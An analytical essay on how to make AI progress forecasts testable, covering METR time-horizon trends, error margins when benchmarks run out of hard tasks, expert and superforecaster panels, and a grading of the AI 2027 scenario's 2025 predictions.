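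The first version uses the best new model in each period instead of a series of record scores, so it can show a halt or a decline. Applying the same rule to Epoch AI's scores from September 2024 to August 2026 gives a slope of 13.9 points a year, so 14 points a year is a fair rate for comparison. Pro versions should count in the new series because they counted in the old one.

Suppose someone had made this claim when GPT-5 came out in August 2025. The slope for GPT-5 and the best new models of the next six two-month periods is 14.6 points a year, so the claim would have failed. This check relies on hindsight, but it shows that a year of ordinary releases can give a clear answer.

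The claim that progress is exponential needs a rate, because growth of 1% a year is also exponential. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), estimated that the time horizon of AI models doubles about every seven months. To tell that rate from a doubling every four months, an analyst has to distinguish 1.7 doublings a year from 3. Suppose that a record-setting model comes out every two months and that each measured horizon has an error of about half a doubling. A cut-off halfway between the two rates would then give the wrong answer about 13% of the time after a year and 3% after 18 months, so the version of the claim in the table runs for 18 months.

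Ruling out steady growth in hours is easier. If the horizon rose from 5 hours to 40 in one year, adding another 35 hours would bring it to 75 the next year, while another three doublings would bring it to 320. Those predictions are about two doublings apart, which is four times the assumed error.

The "leap" test gives a clear result for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's range for its release date runs from 162.0 to 170.8, and the model scored 166, which makes it a good model but not a leap. The test also requires a second developer's model because a 90% range leaves a 5% chance of landing above it by luck. With about seven records a year, the chance that at least one of them does so is

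$$1 - 0.95^7 \approx 30\%,$$

even if progress is perfectly steady. Someone who waits for a surprising score and then announces a leap will therefore often be wrong.

### When the test runs out of hard tasks

METR's measurement ceiling shows why a claim needs its seventh item. Of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 set, only 31 take a person eight hours or more, even after METR doubled their number, and just five take 16 hours or longer. If a model has a 50% chance on each of five tasks and tries each once, the standard error of its success rate is

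$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{5}} \approx 22\ \text{percentage points.}$$

METR runs each task six times, but adding tasks would reduce the standard error much more than adding attempts. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third and failed on every attempt at about another third. With the same pattern on five tasks, six attempts at each would reduce the standard error only to about 19 points. Using 31 tasks would reduce it to about 8 points.

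The ceiling on METR's January tasks affects low and high forecasts differently. A result above 16 hours would refute a prediction that horizons will stay below eight hours, even though the result's exact value is unreliable. But the tasks can't distinguish a 30-hour horizon from a 60-hour one, so they could refute a 60-hour forecast but not confirm it.

The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026 extend the range of task lengths that can be tested. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the best models, including Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The new tasks may settle some predictions that the old ones couldn't, but only if the people who made those predictions accept results from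 a new test.

A claim can include a rule for such changes. For example, it could move the threshold by the average change in horizon for models tested on both the old and new tasks. When METR revised its tasks in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. The geometric mean is a rise of about 31%, which would move an eight-hour threshold to 10.5 hours. Because the two changes differ so much, the new threshold would be uncertain, and a careful author might treat any result near it as undecided.

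### The panel that forecast the 80% horizon

In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and members of the public predicted the longest 80% horizon that METR would measure by the end of 2026. The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May and gave a starting value of 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

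On 8 May, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The result passed the public's median forecast and came within 18 minutes of the experts' median, with more than seven months to go.

This doesn't show that AI improved that much in three weeks. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview 13 days before the survey opened, so the panel was partly forecasting when METR would publish a result for an existing model. METR's possible 20% correction would also raise 3.1 hours to about 3.7, above all three medians, so this question needs a fixed version too. November's new tasks raise the same problem.

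The experts' longer-range forecast looks inconsistent with their forecast for 2026. An increase in the 80% horizon from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.4 hours at the end of the year implies a doubling about every 216 days. At that rate, the horizon would reach eight hours in September 2027. Yet the median expert gave a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, compared with 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Experts may expect a sharp slowdown, though medians from separate questions don't necessarily reflect any one person's view.

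If the horizon reaches eight hours in 2027, that one early result can't refute the median expert's forecast of 2030, because a median leaves a 50% chance of an earlier date. Judging the forecast requires knowing how much probability the expert gave to 2027. If the expert gave it 4% and a rival forecaster gave it 40%, the result would favour the rival by ten to one.

The same problem limits what we can learn from a tally of hits. The State of AI Report publishes about ten predictions each year and grades them the next. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts. That 48% hit rate would be excellent if the events were very unlikely and poor if they were nearly certain.

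It also matters which beliefs about AI a forecast can test. In a survey about 2025, forecasters predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the best result was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. Epoch AI points out that people who expect human-level AI later don't necessarily expect slower progress on benchmarks. They may think benchmarks are weaker evidence of human-level AI, in which case a missed benchmark forecast would give them little reason to change their minds.

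### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. It contains enough numbers for its creators to grade it. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts overall progress in 2025 at about 65% of the forecast pace.

For each prediction, the graders estimated a multiplier, with 1 meaning on schedule and 0.5 meaning half as fast as forecast. The individual results differed widely:

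- The scenario had scores on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5%, so it made about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about \$20 billion, slightly above the \$18 billion forecast.
- OpenAI's valuation reached \$500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
- The 80% time horizon advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the forecasters' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had originally published, which contained an error.

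The graders then had to combine the multipliers. Averaging within each category before combining the categories gave overall figures between 58% and 66%, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The results differ because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute. If all seven were on schedule and the other eight were at 50%, the average over predictions would be 73%, but the average over categories would be 60% if compute was one of five equally weighted categories.

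AI Futures Project prefers the averages by category because it considers compute less central to the pace of progress. The choice is reasonable, but it changes the headline figure, so forecasters would do better to set the weights before they know the results.

A low multiplier doesn't always mean slow progress. In a reply on Second Thoughts, one of the forecasters explained that a 17% figure for the speed-up of software research was low mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping at the start.

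In the scenario, the takeoff to superintelligence runs from 21 to 32 months after publication. Dividing both figures by the overall pace of 0.65 gives 32 and 49 months, or about December 2027 to May 2029. This assumes that the pace stays constant, but AI Futures Project expected slower growth in compute and staff to delay the takeoff somewhat further.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the estimate from 65% to between 70% and 90%, with 75% as a working figure (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). But they had also dropped the predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 compute, and had begun to grade public and internal research speed-ups separately, so the rise doesn't by itself show that actual progress was catching up with the scenario.

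In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, based on METR's report on Anthropic, that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. This is compatible with the August figure, which averages many measures, because it concerns only the speed-up from AI. Naam, relying on OpenAI's internal data, concludes the opposite, that the scenario greatly overestimates the length of real research tasks AI can do.

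The November result also counted against the forecasters' own model. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026 at less than 4%. The forecasters acknowledged the miss and now all expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The size of the miss depends on METR's estimate of Anthropic's total acceleration. If the true figure were 1.3, the low end of METR's range, and AI caused 80% of the increase, the speed-up from AI would be only about 1.24.
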